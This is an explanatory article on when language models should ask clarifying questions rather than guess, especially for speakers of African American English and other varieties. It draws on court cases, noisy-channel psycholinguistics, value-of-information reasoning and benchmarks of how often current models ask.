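# Clarifying questions and guessed intent for non-native and dialect speakers of English

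## What is at issue when a model guesses what a user means?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People write requests to them in ordinary language, which often leaves open what the person wants. The model can answer based on its best guess at the user's intent, or it can ask a clarifying question about what the request means, before or instead of answering. Roughly, asking makes sense when the user's reply would improve the answer enough to justify the time and patience the question takes. But it also matters why the request was hard to interpret. When people write a dialect of English, or learned English after another language, the difficulty may come from how the model reads the request.

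The same thing happens between people, sometimes at high stakes. In October 2015, detectives in New Orleans questioned Warren Demesme, then 22, about accusations that he had sexually assaulted two girls. He told them that if they thought he did it, he knew that he didn't, "so why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dog", often spelled "dawg", is a form of address like "man" or "buddy". American police must stop questioning a suspect who asks for a lawyer. The detectives continued, and according to prosecutors, Demesme then made admissions. His public defender asked the courts to exclude them. Two lower courts refused, and in October 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court rejected his appeal by six votes to one (Rankin, 2017, *Suspect asks for 'lawyer dog'*).

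The majority gave no reasons. Only Justice Scott Crichton (2017), in *State of Louisiana v. Warren Demesme*, explained his vote, writing that an "ambiguous and equivocal reference to a 'lawyer dog'" did not oblige the detectives to stop. (Later writers, among them Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, attribute those words to the whole court.)

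It is unclear whether the word "dog" decided anything, though headlines suggested it did. McGill (2017), in *Response to man's plea for 'lawyer dog' has internet howling*, pointed out that prosecutors relied on "if y'all think I did it", which they took to make the request conditional. Crichton drew attention to the same preface. The missing comma came from the prosecutors' brief, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The suspect told police 'give me a lawyer dog.'* (2017). The conditional gives a real but weak reason to doubt that Demesme was asking for a lawyer, while "dog" gives none to a listener who knows the usage. By the prosecutors' account, the detectives responded by telling Demesme again that having a lawyer was his choice, which is not the same as asking whether he had just requested one.

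### Ambiguous, underspecified or unfamiliar

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?", which could mean the actor's first credited role or his earliest appearance on screen.

An underspecified request may have a clear goal but leave out something the answer depends on. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether models ask for the right missing fact, gives an example in which Janet had some eggs and ate one. Working out how many are left requires the starting number, which the sentence doesn't give.

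*QuestBench* makes the difference exact by representing a request as a constraint satisfaction problem: a set of variables, rules that link them, some known values, and a target variable whose value the user wants. Ambiguity arises while the reader is turning the words into such a problem, because the words fit more than one. Underspecification arises afterwards, when the problem is settled but the known values leave several values of the target possible. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, measure how much information is missing by a number k, the smallest number of unknowns that would together fix the target whatever their values turned out to be. Suppose a player in a guessing game knows only that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers will separate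 all four, and no two of those questions will, so k is 3. The game can still end after one question if the animal has gills, because only the shark does.

Papers differ in how they use "ambiguity" and "underspecification". *LHAW* (2026), which concerns long tasks for AI agents, makes the same distinction, while *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts a word with several possible meanings or referents as one kind of underspecification. The distinction is useful in practice because ambiguity calls for a question about what the user wants, while underspecification calls for one about the user's circumstances.

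Huang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity "tends to declare itself", because the competing readings are in the text, whereas a model can fill in missing information with an assumption and never show it. That seems right only for a reader who knows both readings. A reader who knows only one of them, or only a wrong one, will think the sentence is clear.

Unfamiliar wording produces this situation. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Student Fellow Project*, law student Alex Walker describes watching a client at a Harvard legal clinic say of someone, "she be drunk". The client spoke African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, in which the sentence is complete and means only that she is often drunk. The interviewer took it to mean that she was drunk at that moment.

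Ambiguity and underspecification are properties of a request, while unfamiliarity depends on who is reading it. Ambiguity is always relative to a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of the sound of "leaped", which also means "loved" in German, though nobody would call the English word ambiguous for that reason. Once the writer's variety and the context are fixed, an ambiguous or underspecified request remains so for every reader. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that even a "perfect model" could not resolve such a prompt, whereas developers can reduce the uncertainty that comes from gaps in a model's knowledge. Unfamiliar wording is a gap of this second kind, because a reader who knows the wording does not have the difficulty.

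There is some evidence of this from human listeners. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested Philadelphia court reporters on everyday spoken AAE. The reporters were certified as at least 95% accurate, but they transcribed only 59.5% of whole utterances correctly and could correctly paraphrase only 33%, according to King and Rickford (2023) in *Language on Trial*. The researchers also tested seven lawyers, three of whom spoke AAE, and the Black lawyers scored much higher than the others, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. The sample is tiny, but the result is what one would expect if the speech was clear and the listeners differed.

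Under the court's rules, reporters were supposed to ask when in doubt, but many said they felt discouraged from doing so. Encouragement would have helped people who had doubts, but the interviewer who heard "she is drunk" saw no reason to ask.

A similar confusion can affect attempts to measure ambiguity in models. Taparia and colleagues generate five paraphrases of a question, collect the model's answer to each, and group the answers by meaning. Their score is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of probability that falls on answers with meaning c. The score is zero when all the answers agree, and they take a high score as a sign that the question needs clarifying. Yet the question in their own illustration, which asks which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the United States on 10 December 1993, scores 0.72 even though it has only one meaning.

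For the larger of two models tested on a set of quiz questions, the "ambiguity" score predicted wrong answers fairly well (0.761, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a separate score for gaps in knowledge did no better than chance. The "ambiguity" score seems to partly capture the model's own sensitivity to wording. If so, a request that is perfectly clear in African American English could count as ambiguous merely because the model answers its Standard English paraphrase differently.

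### Dialect, learner English, typing errors and informal style

Standard English is the prestige written form that schools teach. A dialect, or variety, is a form of a language shared by a community, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Some differences from Standard English are easy to see in writing and harmless, but others change the meaning for a reader who applies Standard English rules. The AAE examples below come from *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), and the other two are well-known features of Indian and Singapore English.

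| Feature | Variety | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | AAE | he be walking to school | He regularly walks to school |
| Copula deletion (no "is" or "are") | AAE | she fun | She is fun |
| Negative concord (several negatives, one negation) | AAE | can't nobody tell you it wasn't meant for you | Nobody can tell you that it wasn't meant for you |
| "-ing" form with verbs of state | Indian English | I am knowing the answer | I know the answer |
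| "Already" for a completed action | Singapore English | I eat already | I have eaten |

A reader who lets the negatives in the third example cancel out, as school grammar teaches, gets the opposite of what the speaker meant.

These patterns are grammar rather than carelessness because they have limits. AAE speakers leave out "is" and "are" but rarely "am", and they keep "is" or "are" at the end of a clause. King and Rickford show this in the testimony of Rachel Jeantel, a witness at a Florida murder trial in 2013, who said "where he at" but also "the area that his daddy house is". Standard English restricts contractions in a similar way, allowing "he's at home" but not "I know where he's". AAE speakers also don't use these features in every sentence. De Timmerman and colleagues examined 100 excerpts of AAE conversation for five such features and found none of them in 37 excerpts.

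Learner English can also depart from Standard English in regular ways, often because the writer carries over a pattern from a first language. But unlike a dialect speaker, the learner is trying to use a particular form and getting it wrong. "I am knowing the answer" is a mistake in the homework of a student in Paris but an ordinary sentence for many people in Delhi. A model cannot distinguish these cases from the sentence alone, though here the meaning is the same in both.

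Typing errors are accidents that the writer would correct if they noticed them. Informal style (lower case, missing punctuation, "lol") is a choice open to writers of every variety. One short message can combine both with dialect grammar. In "she dont be answering thier emails lol", "thier" is a typing error, the missing apostrophe and "lol" are informal style, and "dont be answering" is AAE for a habit of not replying. Rewriting the message as "she isn't answering their emails" would correct the spelling but remove the meaning that she habitually doesn't reply.

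Researchers also have to separate the effects of dialect from those of profanity and informality. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used collection of tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a Standard English version written by a paid online worker. The instructions told workers to expand acronyms, repair punctuation and delete emoticons. Many also removed swear words, so in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swearing than the Standard English version. If a model responds worse to the originals, the reason may be dialect, profanity or informality.

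### Inaccurate and uncharitable readings

A model can misread what a user means, or it can read the meaning correctly but respond as if the writer were at fault or incapable. Suppose a tenant writes, "My landlord be shutting off the heat. What I can do about it?" The tenant is describing a pattern and needs to know how to keep records and make a complaint. A model that reads the request inaccurately takes it to mean that the heat is off now, and suggests blankets and an emergency number. A model that reads it uncharitably recognizes the pattern but assumes that the tenant has stopped paying rent, or explains the law as if to a child.

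A charitable reading assumes that the writer is competent, sensible and well-meaning unless there is evidence otherwise. A model can read a message charitably and still misunderstand it, as when it "corrects" "be shutting off" to "is shutting off" in the tenant's message about the landlord.

Harvey and colleagues found an apparent failure of accuracy in Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?" on a jacket's product page, Rufus gave the fabric and the washing instructions, but when asked "This here jacket machine washable?", it gave links to other jackets. One exchange is weak evidence, though their wider audit also found poorer replies to prompts in several dialects.

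King and Rickford say it is unclear how much of listeners' trouble with an accent comes from real misunderstanding and how much from bias. They cite work by the linguist Donald Rubin in which listeners gave the same recorded voice different comprehension ratings depending on whether they saw a white or an Asian face. The two causes are easier to separate in text, where a model can be given a matched pair of requests with the same content, one in Standard English and one in another variety. If the model grasps the facts in both versions but suspects only one of the tenants, misunderstanding cannot explain the difference.

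### How developers make a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, and either kind of failure could arise at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage it can continue a piece of writing but does not reliably answer a request. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example replies. In preference tuning, people or other models compare several replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated higher. Developers often use these ratings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how a rater would judge a reply and can score far more replies than people have time to read. If raters prefer full answers to questions, the reward model will learn to give questions lower scores. A rater who does not know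 that "be shutting off" describes a habit may also give a high rating to the reply about blankets.

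## When is a question better than a guess?

Psychologists have a well-tested account of how people judge what a writer meant, and in the 1960s decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of more information. Together, these ideas explain why a clarifying question is sometimes worth the trouble, and why a reader who misunderstands a dialect may never think to ask one.

### Working out what the writer probably meant

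Noisy-channel inference treats a message as something that may have changed on its way to the reader, through a slip of the tongue, a typing error or a bad phone line. The reader sees only the words and works back to the meaning with Bayes' rule:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

P(meaning), the prior, is how likely anyone was to mean this before the reader saw the wording. P(words | meaning), the likelihood, is the probability that a writer with this meaning would produce these words, including any slips. The reader multiplies the two for each candidate meaning and scales the results to add up to 1. This gives P(meaning | words), the probability of each meaning given the words.

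In *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested this account with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". The literal meaning, that the candle receives the daughter, fits the wording exactly, but hardly anyone would mean it. The sensible meaning has a far higher prior but requires the writer to have dropped the word "to". Online participants read such sentences and answered questions like "Did the daughter receive something?" Answering "yes" showed that the reader had mentally repaired the sentence.

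Dizikes reports in *Decoding 'noisy' language in daily life*, an article from MIT's news office, that participants kept the literal meaning about half the time when a single change would make the sentence sensible. When it took two changes, they kept the literal meaning about 97% of the time, even for "Onto the cat jumped a table". They were also readier to supply a missing word than to ignore an extra one. That makes sense if they were weighing likelihoods, because a writer can only drop a word that was there but could add almost any word in the language, so any particular insertion is less probable.

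Participants also adjusted to the source. They repaired more sentences when the surrounding material was full of errors, which change the likelihood. They repaired fewer when it was full of silly statements, which change the prior, presumably because it now seemed that this writer might really mean something silly.

*Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* describes nonliteral readings as firmly established but their source as controversial, since people may understand a sentence correctly and go wrong only when they answer a question about it. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, avoid this problem by using the formula to describe what readers achieve, without claiming to explain how they do it. On that basis they could predict how acceptable 494 people would find sentences like "More students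 have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but doesn't compare anything.

### Errors, accents and dialects

If listeners take account of how error-prone a speaker is, they should repair more when they expect mistakes. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) tested this with foreign accents in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*. Two men each recorded the implausible sentences with and without a strong accent (Israeli for one, Hindi for the other), so any difference had to come from the accent rather than the speaker. The first three experiments used answers from 840 American listeners.

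For sentences of the "gave the candle the daughter" type, listeners took the first man literally 30% of the time when he spoke with an accent and 53% when he didn't. For the second man, the figures were 43% and 62%. Listeners took sentences that needed two changes to make sense, such as "The ball kicked the girl", literally about 90% of the time or more in every voice. Mishearing can't explain much of this, because a separate group who transcribed the recordings made relevant errors in at most 5.9% of cases for any sentence type.

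Three further experiments, with 807 new listeners and some sensible sentences mixed in, gave the same pattern, but the effect was smaller. For the second man's "candle" sentences, the gap shrank to 49% against 53%. FORRT's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2026.

Gibson and colleagues describe this as giving the speaker the benefit of the doubt. It helps if the speaker made a slip, but causes a misunderstanding if they said exactly what they meant. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews an experiment by Shiri Lev-Ari that shows such misunderstandings. Listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry". In the local accent, "ferry" sounds like "fairy". The screen showed a ferry and a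 mermaid but no fairy. When the speaker was non-native, listeners more often clicked on the mermaid, which fitted the theme of the earlier pictures, although the instruction was accurate.

This problem is sharper with dialect, because dialect grammar isn't noise. Wu and Cai's model separates a speaker's identity, which includes the forms they can be expected to use, from their fidelity, meaning how reliably their words match their meaning. British listeners think of a hat more often when they hear "bonnet" in an American accent than in a British one, which brings a car to mind. They adjust which forms they expect without changing how much they trust the speaker. A reader who sees "she be drunk" should do the same. A reader who instead decides that the writer is unreliable, and falls back on what people usually say, discards "be", the word that carried the meaning.

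Expecting errors does not always make readers more generous. Brehm, Jackson and Miller (2019), in *Speaker-specific processing of anomalous utterances*, had people read sentences from invented emails after introducing each writer with a photograph and a recording of her voice. Some writers sounded like speakers of Standard American English, some had learned English after Spanish, and some spoke a central Pennsylvania dialect. The test sentences included agreement errors such as "The sign on the taxi actually were lit up", after which readers answered a question about whether there was more than one sign.

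Overall, readers reinterpreted these sentences more often for the Standard English writers than for either of the other groups, the reverse of what the accent studies would suggest. Brehm and colleagues' explanation is that readers repair a sentence when they can tell what the writer must have intended, which is easier when they know the writer's habits. The result is uneven, since readers reinterpreted "the sign on the taxis were" more often for second-language writers than for Standard English writers, and each experiment had only 120 participants. But the sentences were written, so these experiments are closer to a chatbot's situation than the accent studies are.

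In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran 12 psychological experiments, including some of this material, on ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model, with 1,000 runs per item. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT gave the sensible reading in 92% of cases when "to" was missing and 56% when there was an extra "to", as in "gave the daughter to the candle". Vicuna's figures were 54% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Like people, ChatGPT repaired a missing "to" more often than an extra one, but it seems to have repaired sentences more readily than human readers, who took the literal meaning about half the time when one change would have been enough.

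In another of the experiments, the user began by saying that they spoke British or American English, then gave the chatbot words like "bonnet". ChatGPT chose the American meaning 46% of the time with the American user and 36% with the British one, while Vicuna chose it 62% and 33% of the time. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment was also easier than ordinary use, because few people start a conversation by saying which English they speak, and a model usually has to work that out from the same words it is trying to interpret.

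### When the doubt is worth a question

Suppose a reader has settled on the most probable meaning and gives it probability p. If a wrong answer costs L and a right one costs nothing, guessing costs (1 − p) × L on average. A question costs c, which covers the user's time, the delay and any annoyance. If the reply will settle the matter, the reader should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

This is a simple case of the value of information, the expected gain from learning the answer to a question before acting. In general, the reader works out how much the reply would reduce the expected loss from acting, and checks whether that reduction is larger than the loss from asking.

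Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to ask. If a shop gives the same refund whichever of two things the customer meant, L is zero and the question wastes time. But a small doubt can justify a question when a mistake would be serious. An agent that is 95% sure which folder a user wants deleted should probably still check. When some mistakes are worse than others, the best guess may be a less probable meaning, because a cautious action that suits it can have a lower expected loss.

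The simple rule assumes that the question resolves the doubt, but the reply may be vague, or the reader may misunderstand it for the same reason they had trouble with the request. The rule also leaves out the option of covering both meanings in one answer ("If you closed it this year, then… If it was before that…"), which is often better than guessing or asking when both answers are short.

### A closed account

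Someone might write to a company's chatbot, "My account been closed, can I get a refund?" In African American English, stressed "been" would mean that the account closed a long time ago and imply that it is still closed. John Rickford described this use in the 1970s. Unstressed "been" corresponds to Standard English "has been", so the account may have closed last week. Listeners can hear the difference, but ordinary spelling doesn't show it.

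Suppose also that the company refunds only recently closed accounts. The numbers below are invented. Before looking at the wording, a reader thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the account of a customer asking about refunds closed long ago and a 0.7 chance that it closed recently. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 2. The table compares a reader who knows AAE with one who takes the wording for a mistake.

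| | Knows AAE | Takes "been closed" for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this wording if the account closed long ago | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of this wording if it closed recently | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Resulting probability of "long ago" | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Best guess | Long ago | Recently |
| Expected loss from guessing, by this reader's own figures | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Decision when a question costs 2 | Ask | Guess |

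For the reader who knows AAE, "long ago" gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the other reading gets 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability of "long ago" is therefore 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72, and guessing it has a 0.28 chance of being wrong. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong guess, the expected penalty for guessing is 2.8. The penalty for asking is only 2, so the question is worth asking.

The other reader gets 0.015 for "long ago" and 0.07 for "recently", so the probability of "recently" is about 0.82. The expected loss from guessing is then 1.8, and asking seems slightly worse. But if the reader who knows AAE has the likelihoods right, the guess "recently" is wrong 72% of the time and its true expected loss is 7.2. The customer probably gets a confident answer about recently closed accounts that doesn't apply to them.

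Misreading a variety of English leads to the wrong guess, and it can also remove the doubt that would have prompted a clarifying question.

The harm comes from false confidence about the wording rather than from ignorance. Imagine a third reader who has no idea what "been closed" indicates and considers it equally likely under both meanings. The probabilities stay at 0.3 and 0.7, and the expected loss from guessing is 3, so this reader asks. The reader who takes the wording for an error does worse because they treat it as evidence for "recently", when from this writer it is evidence against it.

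Lowering the penalty for asking a question helps only up to a point. The reader in the right-hand column is close to the threshold, and would ask if the penalty were 1.5. But suppose that reader thought the wording had only a 0.01 chance of coming from someone whose account closed long ago. The reader would then estimate the expected loss from guessing at 0.4, and a developer would have to lower the penalty below that before this reader asked.

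Knowing the dialect well doesn't always lead a reader to ask a question either. If the reader who knows AAE put the chance of this wording from a recent customer at 0.05 instead of 0.1, the probability of "long ago" would rise to about 0.84, and the expected loss from guessing would be 1.6. This reader would answer without asking, and would usually be right. We therefore learn little from a model not asking a question until we know whether its guess was correct.

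The example is just as sensitive to the assumption that a question resolves the ambiguity. "So your account has been closed?" is useless, because a customer with either meaning will say yes. "When did it close?" is much better. But suppose that even with this question, the reader who knows AAE has a 10% chance of ending up with the wrong meaning after the reply. The expected loss after asking is then 1, so the question reduces the loss by 1.8, which is not enough to justify asking. Such an error is a real possibility when the user's first message was hard for the model to read, because the reply will come in the same English.

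### Do people ask when it is worth asking?

There is little research on when people choose to ask a clarifying question. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 125 native English speakers from Britain and the United States imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had two kinds of drink, such as cocktails and soft drinks, with either two or four of each. Participants read either that customers were equally likely to want either kind or that they were almost certain to want one in particular. They could then list everything, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted.

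With the long menu, people asked more often when they didn't know the customer's taste (estimated effect 1.58 on the log-odds scale, 95% interval 0.75 to 2.48). Not knowing had no clear effect with the short menu (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), where people who were unsure listed all four drinks.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this through expected regret, the average gap between what the best available action achieves and what the person could have achieved with full information. In the account example, this is the 2.8 that the reader who knows AAE stood to lose by guessing. In the bar, a list that suits the customer is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the nuisance of a long answer. If ε is the chance that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, the regret of the best available answer is the smaller of ε and δ.

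Their fitted values for δ are 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one, and for ε they are 0.49 when the customer's taste was unknown and 0.17 when it was nearly certain. With the short menu, the regret is therefore 0.11 in both cases, so knowing the customer's taste shouldn't affect how often people ask. With the long menu, it is 0.32 when the taste is unknown and 0.17 when it is nearly certain. The model uses a smooth curve to turn regret into a probability of asking, since people don't all switch at one exact point. The predicted rate of asking with the long menu is roughly 62% when the taste is unknown and 49% when it is nearly certain. With the short menu, it is about 44% either way.

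The second experiment used instructions instead of questions. The 118 participants, after two were excluded for failing attention checks, read scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each of several actions. In some scenarios a mistake was trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it was serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

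Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from a little to more, as with a third cabinet, made no difference. Ratings for acting without asking fell at both steps, by 26 points and then by another 8. Serious consequences raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points, which seems small given that the serious case involved a sledgehammer.

The theory also predicts that uncertainty should matter more when mistakes are serious. The first experiment supported this prediction. Tsvilodub and colleagues write that the second did too, but it gives little support, since uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were trivial, with widely overlapping intervals. People in these scenarios seem to have asked whenever there was any doubt, and to have paid only modest attention to the stakes.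 However, they only had to move a slider to ask. Neither experiment varied the drawbacks of asking, which in real life include delay and the risk of looking incompetent, and which differ between users.

### An agent that calculates what a question is worth

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a computer can apply the rule more literally. Its system, REVOIR, uses an existing language model without further training. In the question-answering tests, the model generates five things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and drafts several questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user who has one of the five meanings in mind, updates the scores, and estimates how good its answer would then be. REVOIR asks the best question only if its estimated value, minus a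 penalty for asking, is higher than that of acting at once.

A question carries no penalty if it stays within a word budget. Past the budget, the penalty rises with length and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. The budget also covers the user's expected reply, so a short question that calls for a long explanation still carries a high penalty.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions in which each possible meaning has its own correct answer. They compared it with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty, even when the uncertainty doesn't affect the answer. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Ordinary agents that reasoned in words before acting asked very few questions and were less accurate.

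The second test, ADAPT, involved cooking tasks in a simulated household where the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44%, while asking roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR even did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. The penalty for asking a question was close to zero in this test, so REVOIR's advantage over that agent didn't come from sparing the user questions. Which questions an agent asks and how it uses the replies evidently matter, as well as how many it asks.

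REVOIR also takes into account that users can correct a wrong answer. When the question-answering test allowed corrections, it often answered first and left the user to correct any mistake. On the small model that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used for this comparison, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were allowed. In the closed-account example, if a correction reduces the loss from a wrong answer from 10 to 3, the reader who knows AAE has an expected loss of only 0.84 from guessing, and should guess.

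That works only when the user can see that the answer is wrong. The simulated users in the experiment knew exactly what they had meant and objected when the answer missed it. But a customer whose account closed years ago has no reason to object to "Yes, you can get a refund", because nothing in the answer shows that it assumes a recent closure. A chatbot that guesses could make correction much easier by stating its assumption, for example "Yes, since your account closed recently".

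Language models simulated the users in both tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases (81%). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say testing with real users is an important next step. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it will undervalue a question that helps only after a follow-up.

For dialect speakers, the more serious limitation is that the language model generates the five candidate meanings. If the account closed recently in all five, every imagined customer will answer "When did it close?" with something like "last week." The answer will then appear to change nothing, so REVOIR will give the question no value.

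Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model rate in words how well each meaning fits the conversation. They chose not to score meanings by the probability the model assigns to the user's exact words, which is the likelihood in the noisy-channel formula, because those probabilities often change with typing errors and length, which have no bearing on the meaning. Rating in words should make the scores less sensitive to spelling, but they still depend on whether the model can recognize what "been" can mean.

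## How often do current models ask?

Chat models rarely ask clarifying questions unless their instructions encourage it. In a test from November 2026, seven models asked about at most 11% of requests from which researchers had removed important information. It is harder to say whether that is too few, because most tests count questions without measuring the consequences of guessing.

### Making real requests vague

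For *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) built VagueBench, the benchmark behind that figure, by removing parts of complete requests so that they knew exactly what each vague version left out. They started with over 100,000 requests that people had typed into a commercial AI assistant. They then used rules and language models to discard requests that were unsafe, depended on earlier conversation or had too little detail to remove. This left 4,930 requests, about 5% of the original set.

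Language models then listed what each request contained, separating intents (the tasks the user wanted done) from details (how to do them). The average request had 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. Two graduate students did the same for 50 requests, and their results agreed well with the models' results.

Zhang and colleagues remove information from requests in two steps. Their example starts as "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". The intent-vague version drops the words that identify the task but keeps every detail, becoming "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The fully vague version also drops most of the details, leaving "Help me work on this article". On average, an intent-vague request keeps 77% of the original's intents and details, and a fully vague one keeps 19%.

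A language model simulates the user. It is given the complete request and reveals a missing detail only when the chat model asks about it. In one case, the user wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, with a private room and a budget of about $120 a head, but has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food". If the chat model asks about budget, the simulated user replies "around $120 per person". If the question matches none of the missing details, the reply is something like "you decide for me".

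The simulated user never volunteers extra details. When asked "any requirements for your meal?", it mentions only the occasion, while a real person would probably bring up the private room as well. If a question clearly covers two missing details, the simulated user gives both. These rules make the test repeatable, but they reward specific questions more than real users might. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user is too cooperative in another respect, because real people also give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

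### What the models did

The test set has 250 complete requests and two vague versions of each. Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial models and four that anyone can download. The table gives each model's ask rate, the share of requests it answered with a clarifying question.

| Model | Intent-vague requests | Fully vague requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
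| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Larger models do not clearly ask more often. GPT-oss-120B has about 15 times as many parameters as the two smallest models, yet its rate of asking about fully vague requests was only two percentage points higher. The amount of missing information also made little difference, except for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for clarification on one fewer fully vague request than intent-vague requests, although the fully vague requests were missing far more information.

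In these figures, a response counts as asking only if its main purpose is to get information and it doesn't also give a complete answer. This excludes a common kind of reply, in which the model gives an answer, such as a list of five restaurants, and then asks whether the user has other preferences. Such a reply is often sensible, because the user gets something useful at once and can still correct it.

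Zhang and colleagues also tried a system prompt (instructions given to the model before the conversation) that encouraged questions. Qwen3.5-27B then asked about 38.4% of intent-vague requests and 47.2% of fully vague ones. They conclude that the model could already ask and that training had suppressed the habit. But with the same prompt it also asked about 42.8% of the complete requests, which needed no question. The prompt made the model much more likely to ask but hardly improved its ability to tell when a question was needed. Their training method, DialogGRPO, improved that ability far more.

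### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

Perhaps models fail to ask because they don't notice that a request is unclear. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested this with 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had labelled 425 of them unambiguous and 575 ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Su and Cardie gave ten models each question twice, once to answer and once to say whether it was ambiguous.

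The models nearly always answered. Their rates of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.2% to 4.9%, even though Su and Cardie counted clarifying questions that came with an answer as well as those that didn't. When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous instead of answering them, most of the models identified more than half of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't show it, probably because training rewards direct answers.

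The results for clear questions weaken the first part of that conclusion. The table covers six of the ten models and gives the share of each type of question that a model called ambiguous in one test and asked about in the other.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
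| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Some of these models seem to detect ambiguity, but weakly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the ten, and it called ambiguous questions ambiguous only 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B called about two-thirds of the questions ambiguous whether they were or not, so its answers are almost no evidence that it recognized ambiguity. A model that asked a question every time it called something ambiguous would have bothered many users who had been clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

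Models also detected some kinds of ambiguity more than others. When they correctly called a question ambiguous, they tended to point out that several people or things share a name. They gave less weight than human annotators did to uncertainty about scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent or a single battle.

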